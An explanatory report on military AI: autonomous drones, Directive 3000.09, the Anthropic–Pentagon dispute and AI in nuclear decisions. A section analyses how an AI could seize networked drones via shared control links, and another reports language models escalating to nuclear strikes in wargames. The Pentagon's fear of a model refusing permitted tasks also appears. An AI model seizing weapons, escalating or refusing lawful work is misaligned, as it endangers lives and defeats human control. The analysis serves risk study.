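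Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at CSIS, reported in 2025 that autonomous navigation of this sort raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to about 70–80%. At 15%, a unit needs nearly seven drones per hit on average, and at 75% it needs 1.3. These are wartime estimates, not results of a controlled trial, so better drones or more experienced crews may explain some of the gain.

A person still recognises the target, selects it and decides to attack, so a drone used this way is not an autonomous weapon. But once the link has failed, the operator can't call off the attack, even if an ambulance pulls up beside the marked vehicle.

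### The X-62A test aircraft

The X-62A is an F-16 fighter jet that the US Air Force modified so experimental software can fly it. In September 2023, the Air Force and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had machine-learned software fly it in mock dogfights against a human pilot in an ordinary F-16. The two jets came within about 2,000 feet (600 metres) of each other. The dogfights were part of a series of 21 test flights that began in December 2022.

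Safety pilots sat in the X-62A throughout and could switch the software off, but DARPA said they never had to during the dogfights. DARPA did not say who won. In a simulator in 2020, similar software beat an experienced F-16 pilot five times out of five.

These tests are good evidence that software can handle the flying in close air combat, which is among the hardest things a pilot does. They provide little evidence about the other functions, because there was only one opponent and the testers had told the software which aircraft was that opponent.

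### Uncrewed combat aircraft in 2026

The US Air Force is buying pilotless jets, called Collaborative Combat Aircraft, to fly alongside crewed fighters. The first models are General Atomics' YFQ-42A and Anduril's YFQ-44A.

In October 2026, an F-22 fighter pilot commanded an uncrewed YFQ-44A in flight. ExecutiveGov's *F-22 Pilot Directs YFQ-44A CCA in Airborne Control Test* reports that the pilot gave broad tactical instructions and that software on board the YFQ-44A worked out how to follow them, performing manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks.

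Both models have also fired real missiles, the YFQ-44A in July and the YFQ-42A in November, according to Indian Defense News' *Collaborative Combat Aircraft History* (2026). The YFQ-42A's target was digital, so there was no real aircraft to hit. The test showed the jet can carry and launch an air-to-air missile, but not how well it would find or identify an enemy. The Air Force has not published a success rate for either aircraft.

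The software is less settled than the aircraft. *U.S. Air Force Awards CCA Production Contracts* (D'Urso, 2026) reports that the Air Force awarded contracts in June for both the aircraft and the software that flies their missions. In late September, an Air Force general said the service was still "getting close" to choosing a software supplier, according to Shephard Media's *US Air Force CCA programme to achieve multiple milestones in the coming months*.

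The Air Force wants more than 150 aircraft of the first designs by the end of the decade, 500 combat-ready ones by 2032 and eventually a fleet of 1,000. The Pentagon also wants a new headquarters, Autonomous Warfare Command, to bring together the military's separate drone programmes. It is due to begin work by 1 October 2027, according to a memo obtained by Vincent (2026) and reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

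### Where language models come in

Most of this software is narrow: it can steer an explosive into a tank but can't hold a conversation. Language models are kept out of that job in part because the largest ones need more memory than a small drone can carry, and because they respond too slowly. If a drone flies at 30 metres a second and its camera takes 30 pictures a second, software that processes every picture can correct the drone's course every metre. A chatbot that took two seconds to reply would correct it every 60 metres.

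Language models are used at an earlier stage, in planning and analysis. In March 2026, The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight* quoted the Washington Post as saying that Anthropic's Claude was "deeply embedded in the military's systems" and that the Pentagon was using it in support of its bombing campaign in Iran. That support could range from summarising documents to suggesting targets, so the report is evidence that the military used a language model during a war, but not that the model chose what to bomb.

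The Pentagon plans to go further. In June it announced a network of AI agents to help with battle management, decisions and targeting. They are probably built on language models, as most agents now are. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes a revision of American targeting doctrine that the military approved in April but did not announce. The doctrine says that humans currently initiate actions, but describes future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It says the speed of future warfare may require "completely autonomous systems", but warns that relying on AI alone raises serious moral and legal problems.

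Asked about the doctrine, a Pentagon official said that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that the department's AI does not "autonomously select or strike targets". This is compatible with the doctrine, because the official was describing current systems and the doctrine describes possible future ones. Taken literally, though, the official's claim is hard to reconcile with guns like the Phalanx, unless the department doesn't count their older software as AI.

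### Directive 3000.09 and its waiver

American policy does not forbid weapons that fire without human approval, though people often assume it does. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* notes that the original 2012 directive neither banned autonomous weapons nor required a "human in the loop", a phrase it never used. The 2023 version takes the same approach.

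The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) instead requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it sets no fixed level. A commander who switches on a defensive gun and lets it choose its targets may have exercised enough judgment, depending on the circumstances.

An autonomous weapon normally needs approval before formal development and again before the military puts it into use. Three senior officials must agree each time, including the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Among other things, they check that the weapon will finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended, and that if it can't, it will stop or ask an operator. They also check how well it is protected against "unauthorized parties interfering with the operation of the system",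 which would include an AI trying to seize it.

Several kinds of weapon don't need this review:

- semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected
- supervised systems that defend bases, crewed ships and vehicles, or deployed drones by firing at objects such as incoming missiles, but not at people
- weapons that use non-lethal, non-physical force, such as jamming, against equipment

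The directive also doesn't apply to "cyberspace capabilities", so a military hacking agent like those in the earlier tests would fall outside it altogether.

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need", a term the directive does not define. The general rules on testing and human judgment, set out elsewhere in the directive, still apply. But the waiver removes the step at which officials from outside the weapon's programme would check whether the programme had followed those rules. The directive does not limit how long a waiver lasts.

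Outsiders know little about how the review works in practice. Breaking Defense (2023) reports that a Pentagon spokesperson said in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to go through it. Either nobody had proposed a weapon that needed the review, or officials had waived it. Breaking Defense could not establish whether any weapon had gone through the review since then. Human Rights Watch (2023), which campaigns against autonomous weapons, calls the waiver a significant loophole. War on the Rocks defends the exemptions for defensive systems, arguing that the military's ordinary reviews are enough to make them safe. That is reasonable, given how long such systems have been in service, but it does not address the waiver, which could apply to a new kind of attacking weapon.

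### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In early 2026, the US government and Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, entered a legal fight over whether language models should control weapons. The Pentagon wanted Claude to be available for "all lawful uses". According to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, Anthropic objected to its use for mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Talks broke down, and on 3 March Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth formally designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers that might expose military systems to sabotage.

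Anthropic argues that AI models are not reliable enough for safe use in autonomous weapons, according to The Daily Record's *Federal judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklisting* (2026), a Reuters report. The Pentagon says private companies should not be able to constrain military action, and it has its own concerns about reliability. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), a law firm's summary, says the government pointed to an agency where Claude would not answer researchers' questions, and to a possible operation that Anthropic considered a breach of its terms of use. The Pentagon feared that people could die if the model refused to cooperate during an operation.

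Anthropic worries that a weapon will attack when it shouldn't, while the Pentagon worries that a system will fail to act when it should. Both could be right about the same model. The directive's definition of failure, the "inability of the system to perform as intended", covers both errors.

Training a model to refuse doubtful requests makes wrongful attacks less likely but wrongful refusals more likely. If a planning tool wrongly refuses a request, staff can do the work themselves, though perhaps too slowly, whereas nobody can undo a strike. With a fully autonomous weapon, there may be nobody who can correct either error in time. A 1% rate of wrong selections would mean about 10 wrong attacks in every 1,000, and weapons running the same software could all make the same mistake at once.

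The courts have not decided which side is right about reliability, because the cases are about procurement law. Hegseth issued two designations under different laws, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court. In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked one designation in March and ruled it "illegal and baseless" in August. On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. upheld the other by two votes to one. According to Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority reasoned that the second law does not require a bad motive. It was enough that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks that the contract allowed.

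The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using Anthropic's products in their work for it. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The request was still pending two days later, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably grant it, because the judges had reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018.

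Whatever the outcome, one company's refusal does little to keep language models out of weapons, because the Pentagon can buy from other companies or use models that anyone can download. For this question, Anthropic's stated reason matters more than its contract. A company that sells a model has an interest in calling it reliable, and Anthropic said the opposite. But Anthropic also markets itself on safety, so the statement serves its interests too, and an outside test of models in this role would be better evidence.

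### From one weapon to a force

Steering a single drone is very different from commanding an armed force. An intruder would first need access to the control links, the radio and satellite connections that carry orders to each weapon. An F-22 pilot can direct a YFQ-44A because the two aircraft authenticate each other. Software that flew as well as the pilot but lacked this access could not direct the drone.

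The more systems a group of weapons shares, the more of them an intruder could control after one successful attack. Suppose an intruder has a 30% chance of taking control of any one drone. If ten drones are protected separately, the chance of taking all ten is 0.3¹⁰, or about six in a million. If all ten take orders from one control station, and the intruder has a 30% chance of taking over that station, the chance of taking all ten is also 30%. American drones are spread over many programmes with different equipment. A single command would make them easier to use together, but it might also lead to more shared systems, and so to larger losses if one of those systems failed.

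An intruder would also need ground crews, who fuel aircraft, load missiles, repair faults and prepare each flight. Suppose a base has 100 uncrewed jets, and ten are in the air, each with two missiles and fuel for three more hours. An intruder who took over all ten would have 20 missiles and three hours to use them. The other 90 jets would stay on the ground, since crews who had just lost control of ten aircraft would have good reason not to launch more. Such a takeover could kill many people, but it could not last without human help.

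Drones that fly only once need no repairs or refuelling, so this protection is weaker for them. People still have to build them, charge them and attach the explosives, but a store of armed drones ready for launch would depend on far fewer people than a squadron of jets.

Militaries are also trying to automate some support work. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* reports that the US Army wants autonomous units for supply as well as combat, and plans to speed up work on autonomous resupply boats so that they enter service by the 2028 financial year. Someone would still have to load the ammunition these boats deliver into a weapon. Báo Mới's *Boeing tham gia sản xuất UAV chiến đấu FQ-42A*, a Vietnamese news report, says that much about the new jets' deployment, recovery, maintenance and daily operation remains to be worked out. The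 memo on the new command also tells the armed services to create careers in robotics, which suggests that the Pentagon expects uncrewed forces to need many people for years.

### Why drones are a nearer target than nuclear missiles

Networked drones are an easier target for an AI than nuclear missiles. They need no presidential order, and few have coded locks. Many have to accept orders by radio while moving, whereas a missile in a silo can sit idle for years. Drone makers also use more commercial parts and change their software more often, so defenders have more to check.

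Most importantly, the hardware obstacle is much lower for an uncrewed jet than for a nuclear launch system, because the jet's designers want software to be able to do everything except, for now, choose the target and decide to fire. If the human decision reaches the aircraft as a message, this protection is only as good as the aircraft's ability to tell real messages from false ones.

AI systems may still be far from taking over military drones, even though drones are a nearer target than nuclear weapons. No public evidence shows that an AI agent has taken control of a military drone, and no public test has measured whether one could. Military links use encryption, and the directive requires protection against tampering. A stolen drone would also do far less harm than a nuclear weapon, since it carries a few missiles at most and a single nuclear warhead can destroy a city centre.

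More autonomy could make drones either harder or easier to seize. If a drone needs no link after launch, an intruder can't redirect it in flight, which is one reason Ukraine's final-approach software works so well against jamming. But its owners can't recall it either, so they couldn't stop it if someone had altered its software or target before launch.

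## AI advice and automation in nuclear launch decisions

AI could affect whether someone fires a nuclear weapon without anyone seizing it, either because people delegate the launch decision to AI or because its advice influences their decision. In both cases the launch order would be genuine, so the codes, crews and locks that stop an intruder would offer little protection.

The Los Angeles Times' *How AI could put humanity at risk* (2026) reports RAND's conclusion that AI could not cause the use of nuclear weapons "at present", because the command systems have strict safeguards. RAND added that this could change if governments put AI models into the chain of decisions. The strength of the safeguards therefore depends on both what governments automate and how well AI systems can hack.

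### How Perimeter worked

The best-known precedent for automating a nuclear launch is Perimeter, the Soviet system also called Dead Hand. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) describes how it worked. Once someone switched it on, it monitored sensors for radiation, ground tremors and changes in air pressure that would indicate a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one, it checked whether it still had a communications link to the leadership. If the link was down, it treated the leaders as dead and passed launch authority to a lower-level official in a protected bunker.

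People therefore decided whether to turn the system on and, at the end, whether to fire. In between, the machine determined whether an attack had happened and whether the leaders had survived it. The official in the bunker would probably have had little other information.

Perimeter looked for explosions, not approaching missiles, so a false warning of a missile attack would not have triggered it. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system falsely reported an American attack. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged that the computer was wrong and did not report the warning to his superiors.

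The system's purpose was to guarantee retaliation even if a first strike killed the leadership. In 2019, the American writers Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued that the United States may need a similar system because newer weapons leave too little time to respond. One argument for such a system is that a leader who is sure of retaliation has less reason to fire early on an uncertain warning.

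The case is much weaker if the system also replaces the official in the bunker. An intruder who could fake the sensor data and cut the communications link would then not have to deceive a person as well, which would remove one of the main obstacles to seizure. A machine-learning system would also be harder for its owners to predict than Perimeter, which followed fixed rules.

### Automation as a threat

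A state might also automate its weapons to make its threats more believable. A threat to start a nuclear war against another nuclear power is hard to believe, because the state that carried it out would probably be destroyed in return. Schwartz and Horowitz compare the problem to a game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to. A leader who hands the launch decision to a computer does something similar, because software doesn't factor in retaliation unless someone programs it to.

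They tested this idea on British respondents with a scenario set in 2030. Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member, and warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against its forces. Respondents first read a version with a vague warning, then one in which Vladimir Putin explicitly threatens to fire at least one nuclear weapon at NATO targets in Europe. In some versions Putin keeps control of the decision to launch, and in others an AI system will launch automatically if Russian sensors detect NATO missiles or aircraft.

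The first experiment, in September 2023, had 800 participants from the general public. On average, they rated Russia about 12 percentage points more likely to carry out the threat when it was automated. With the automated threat, 20% strongly opposed defying Russia, compared with 11% when Putin kept control.

The wording may have exaggerated the difference, because it specified that a computer "rather than Putin" would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz dropped that phrase for a second experiment with about 1,060 people in February 2024. Participants still found the automated threat more believable, but it no longer had a statistically significant effect on their willingness to defy Russia.

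In October 2024, the researchers presented both versions of the threat to 117 members of parliament (MPs). The MPs estimated the probability of a Russian launch at 38.5% with Putin in control and 39.1% with automation, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Yet they were 9 percentage points less likely to support defying the automated threat, a net change of about ten MPs. The researchers suggest that MPs felt less certain about what a machine would do, or thought that backing down would be easier to justify to voters.

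In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (August 2026), Schwartz and Horowitz called these changes of 9 to 13 points "meaningful but modest" and noted that large percentages of both groups did not change their minds at all.

Real effects might be even smaller, because the researchers told participants that British and American intelligence had confirmed that the system was switched on. A real government would have to work that out for itself, and Schwartz and Horowitz say Russia would be very unlikely to share the program's code and might be bluffing. The experiments are therefore better evidence that a state could gain from claiming to have automated its weapons than that it could gain from automating them. A bluff would bring some of the benefit without the risk of an accidental launch.

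### Where AI enters warning, intelligence and advice

Militaries seem to have little interest in AI that decides when to launch. AI Frontiers cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military, none of which involved using AI for nuclear decisions. Militaries are more likely to use AI earlier in the process, when informing leaders about what is happening.

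AI could be used for early warning. Optimists hope that it could search sensor data faster than people can, with fewer false alarms and missed attacks, which would give leaders more time to think. But Schwartz and Horowitz note that machine learning needs examples, and there is almost no real data on nuclear war. Developers would have to rely largely on simulated attacks, and the system could fail if a real one looked different.

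A much simpler Soviet program, VRYAN, shows how bad data can mislead. It estimated the risk of an American first strike, but officials fed it selective data that tended to confirm their belief that the United States was aggressive. The biased results contributed to a scare in 1983, when the Soviet Union raised the readiness of its nuclear forces during a NATO exercise called Able Archer.

Language models are already used in intelligence work. Futurism, relaying a 2025 Politico report, quotes an expert who has heard senior commanders also ask for AI that could use the results of war games to advise them in a crisis.

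AI used outside the military can also mislead leaders. Dnes.bg's *Как фалшивите видеоклипове могат да доведат до края на света?*, a Bulgarian summary of a *Foreign Affairs* article by Erin Dumbacher, warns that a fake video could convince a leader that an enemy was about to strike. It cites a 2022 fake in which Ukraine's president told Ukrainians to lay down their arms and a 2023 one in which Putin announced full mobilisation. Neither is known to have affected a nuclear decision. A leader could check a video against warning sensors, but they could not confirm or disprove a claim that an attack was only being planned.

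### Automation bias

Automation bias is people's tendency to trust a computer's output too much and check it too little. Petrov did the opposite in 1983, when he doubted a computer's false warning. The worry is that an officer used to a more impressive machine would accept the same warning.

In *Why the most dangerous AI may be the one we trust too much*, Thorne relays a CNN investigation of a case from spring 2026, during the war with Iran. An American special operations analyst asked a chatbot to assess intelligence about a Chinese ship in the Middle East, and the chatbot wrongly identified the cargo as parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI to write up the claim in the standard format for intelligence reports. By the time an official found the mistake, aircraft had taken off and an armed team was preparing to board the ship.

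The second use of AI may have mattered as much as the first. Once the claim was in a standard report, it looked like any other intelligence, and readers may not have known it came from a chatbot. Telling leaders to be sceptical of AI doesn't help if they can't tell where their staff have used it.

One of CNN's sources said the report "almost started a war", but that is one person's judgement, and a clash over a ship would have been many steps from a nuclear launch. An official caught the error in time, as Petrov did. But the case shows that a language model's mistake can reach a military operation involving two nuclear powers.

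People also check less when they are in a hurry. According to AI Frontiers, leaders have traditionally had about 15 to 30 minutes to verify an attack and choose a response, and manoeuvring hypersonic missiles could cut this to less than ten. This may overstate the problem for countries with warning satellites, which could still detect the heat of the rocket that launches such a missile. The main effect would be later detection by radar, which still matters because American procedure uses radar to confirm satellite warnings.

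### Why most alarms would be false

Most alarms from even a very accurate warning system will be false if attacks are rare enough. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system checks once a day for an attack. It detects 99% of real attacks and gives a false alarm on 0.1% of days without one. The chance of an attack on any given day is 1 in 100,000.

Over a million days, there would be about 10 attacks. The system would detect nearly all of them, but it would also give about 1,000 false alarms. Only about 1% of its alarms would be real (9.9 out of 1,009.9), even though it would be right on 99.9% of days.

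If p is the chance of an attack, s the share of attacks the system detects and f its false-alarm rate, then the share of alarms that are real is ps / (ps + (1 − p)f). The table shows how this share changes with the circumstances.

| Situation | Chance of an attack that day | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| One system, ordinary day | 1 in 100,000 | 1% |
| One system with a tenth as many false alarms | 1 in 100,000 | 9% |
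| Two independent systems that agree | 1 in 100,000 | 91% |
| One system during a severe crisis | 1 in 100 | 91% |

A second independent system helps far more than a tenfold improvement in the first. The American rule that two kinds of sensor should confirm an attack follows this logic. But if the same AI model interpreted the data from both, one flaw could produce both alarms. If the second alarm always repeated the first, the share of alarms that were real would stay at 1%.

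An alarm is much more credible during a crisis, but only if the crisis is real. If a fake video or a biased forecast convinces leaders that an attack is likely, they will treat a false alarm as probably true. Two AI errors could reinforce each other in this way, even if neither would be enough to start a war on its own.

Automation bias makes false alarms more dangerous by weakening the human check. The system in this example gives a false alarm about once every 1,000 days. If officers reject 99% of these, a false alarm reaches the leadership about once every 274 years. If they trust the machine more and reject only 90%, one reaches the leadership about every 27 years. Long experience with the system might encourage that trust, because officers would see it give the right answer nearly every day.

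### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Researchers have also tested what language models do when they make the decisions themselves. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) summarises the earlier work. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues found that several models tended to escalate simplified conflicts. Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a crisis scenario between the United States and China. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, and their choices depended heavily on how the researchers framed the scenario.

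Jacquelyn Schneider of Stanford University, who worked on both studies, also ran war games in which five widely available models acted as strategic decision-makers. Hirsh (2025) reports in *The AI Doomsday Machine Is Closer to Reality Than You Think* that Schneider saw a disturbing pattern in the results and was unsure how to interpret it. All these studies used models that are now old.

Payne, a researcher at King's College London, used newer models: GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. They played 21 games as the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union. Both sides moved at the same time. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose one of 30 actions, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The action could differ from the announcement.

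In 95% of the games (20 of 21), at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for military targets on or near a battlefield. In 76%, at least one side threatened a strategic attack, meaning a large-scale strike on the enemy's homeland. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession.

Deadlines seemed to make a large difference. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Payne acknowledges that the games with deadlines also had different storylines, so the deadline may not explain the whole difference. Still, the result is a reason not to trust an AI adviser just because it seemed cautious in a test without a deadline, since a real nuclear decision might have to be made in minutes.

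A LessWrong post, *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, objects to how Payne simulated accidents. Nuclear-level actions had a 5–15% chance of turning into something more extreme, and accidents never made an action milder. The 21 games had 46 accidents, which caused two of the three all-out wars. In both cases GPT-5.2 had chosen a less extreme action. Gemini chose all-out war deliberately in the third.

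The objection holds for the count of all-out wars, which Payne's paper also attributes mostly to accidents. It applies less to the widespread use of tactical weapons, because the models often chose those strikes themselves and gave reasons for them.

The 95% figure is also easy to misread, because it counts games, not decisions. It does not mean that AI chose nuclear weapons 95% of the time. According to the post, even the most aggressive model chose nuclear strikes on military targets, or anything more extreme, in at most 11% of its actions. The games averaged about 16 turns, or 31 actions between the two players. If each action had an independent 10% chance of being a nuclear strike, about 96% of games would include at least one (1 − 0.9³¹).

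The scoring also gave a model that played to win a reason to escalate. Territory generally shifted towards the side that took the more extreme action, and a large enough lead won the game. The cities were imaginary, so the model lost nothing real if they were destroyed. No humans played Payne's game, so it can't show whether people would have been more careful under the same rules.

Payne does not present the games as a forecast of what a government would do, and writes that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions. The results are more relevant to the advice a model might give. A president who asked a model for options in a crisis might get a list that treated a small nuclear strike as an ordinary step and included no concessions. Whether that mattered would depend on how critically the president and the staff read the list.

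### Promises to keep humans in control

In late 2024, US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States had promised in 2022 to keep a human "in the loop" for every such decision, and Congress supported the principle in the policy statement attached to the 2025 defence budget law. A senior Trump administration official told Politico in 2025 that the administration also supported human control.

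Schwartz and Horowitz say that Britain and France have made similar commitments, but do not list Russia among the countries that have. By contrast, North Korea's 2022 law requires an automatic strike in some circumstances, though a human officer could presumably carry it out.

None of this is a binding international ban. In August 2026, Schwartz and Horowitz described the agreement between Washington and Beijing as informal and called for a legally binding one that includes more nuclear states. They concede that such a treaty would be extremely hard, perhaps impossible, to verify. Inspectors can count missiles, but a government could automate a launch by changing secret software. A government caught cheating would still face worse consequences under a treaty than without one.

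The promises also barely cover AI's influence on the people who make the decision. If a president ordered a launch because of a false AI-written report, a human would still be in control in the sense that Biden and Xi agreed to. The expert Jon Wolfsthal told Politico in 2025 that "as far as we can tell" the Pentagon had no standing guidance on whether or how to use AI in nuclear command systems. The Pentagon may have secret guidance.

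Hirsh also reports that nuclear decisions about targets and escalation are becoming harder to separate from conventional ones. The error about the Chinese ship occurred in a conventional operation, which a promise about nuclear launches would not cover. Directive 3000.09 doesn't cover the error either, because it regulates weapons, not intelligence reports.

### Would leaders hand over the decision?

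In the AI Frontiers article, Peter W. Singer says he thinks that fears of AI launching nuclear weapons distract from more realistic dangers. His main argument is that leaders would not give up the most important decision of their lives, and that authoritarian leaders would be even less willing to do so than elected ones. He adds that militaries want AI to find and strike moving targets quickly, whereas nuclear weapons are mostly for large targets that planners chose long ago.

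This argument is persuasive for a leader who is alive and in command, but it applies less well to a system like Perimeter. A leader who expects to die in a first strike gives up nothing by arranging for a machine to act afterwards. Schwartz and Horowitz agree that most leaders are unlikely to automate a launch, but they think automation could tempt a state that fears losing its leadership or is losing a conventional war. Perimeter still left the final decision to a person, which suggests that Soviet leaders did not fully trust a machine either.

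Singer also says leaders would not blindly follow an AI's advice against their own judgement. That may be true, but AI can also affect what their judgement is based on. The people preparing to board the Chinese ship were following their own judgement, based on a report that seemed to give them good reason to act.

The psychologist Paul Slovic and the security researcher Herbert Lin took the opposite view in *AI doesn't need "superintelligence" or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, published in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in October 2026. Slovic is known for research on "psychic numbing", people's tendency to feel less concern as the number of victims grows. Earlier that year, in *Charting a Path Beyond Nuclear Weapons*, Slovic (2026) warned that AI's deceptions and those of our own minds may make nuclear war inevitable unless countries eliminate nuclear weapons.

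The claim in the title is well supported if "start" means to contribute to a human decision. Neither VRYAN nor the chatbot that misread the ship's cargo was superintelligent or malicious, yet both contributed to dangerous military moves. But no AI error is known to have brought a country close to a nuclear launch, and people found the mistake in time in the false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983. That record is encouraging, but it covers only a few cases, and the machines involved were less persuasive than today's AI systems.

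The warning that nuclear war may be inevitable depends on how the yearly risk changes over time. A constant 0.5% yearly chance of nuclear war would add up to about 39% over a century and keep rising towards certainty. If the yearly chance started at 0.5% but halved every decade, the total would never exceed about 10%. Abolishing nuclear weapons would remove the risk, but steadily improving safeguards could also keep war from becoming nearly certain.

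Singer and Slovic disagree less than their headlines suggest, since both think AI is making nuclear war more likely. Singer says this is partly because AI gives leaders false information and less time. The two differ more on what to do. Singer regards pledges to keep AI away from nuclear weapons as largely symbolic and would rather limit hypersonic missiles, while Slovic wants to reduce the risk of nuclear use now and eventually eliminate the weapons. Singer is probably right that a pledge about launch decisions changes little for leaders who never meant to hand those decisions to AI, but it could still matter for a state tempted to build its own version of Perimeter.
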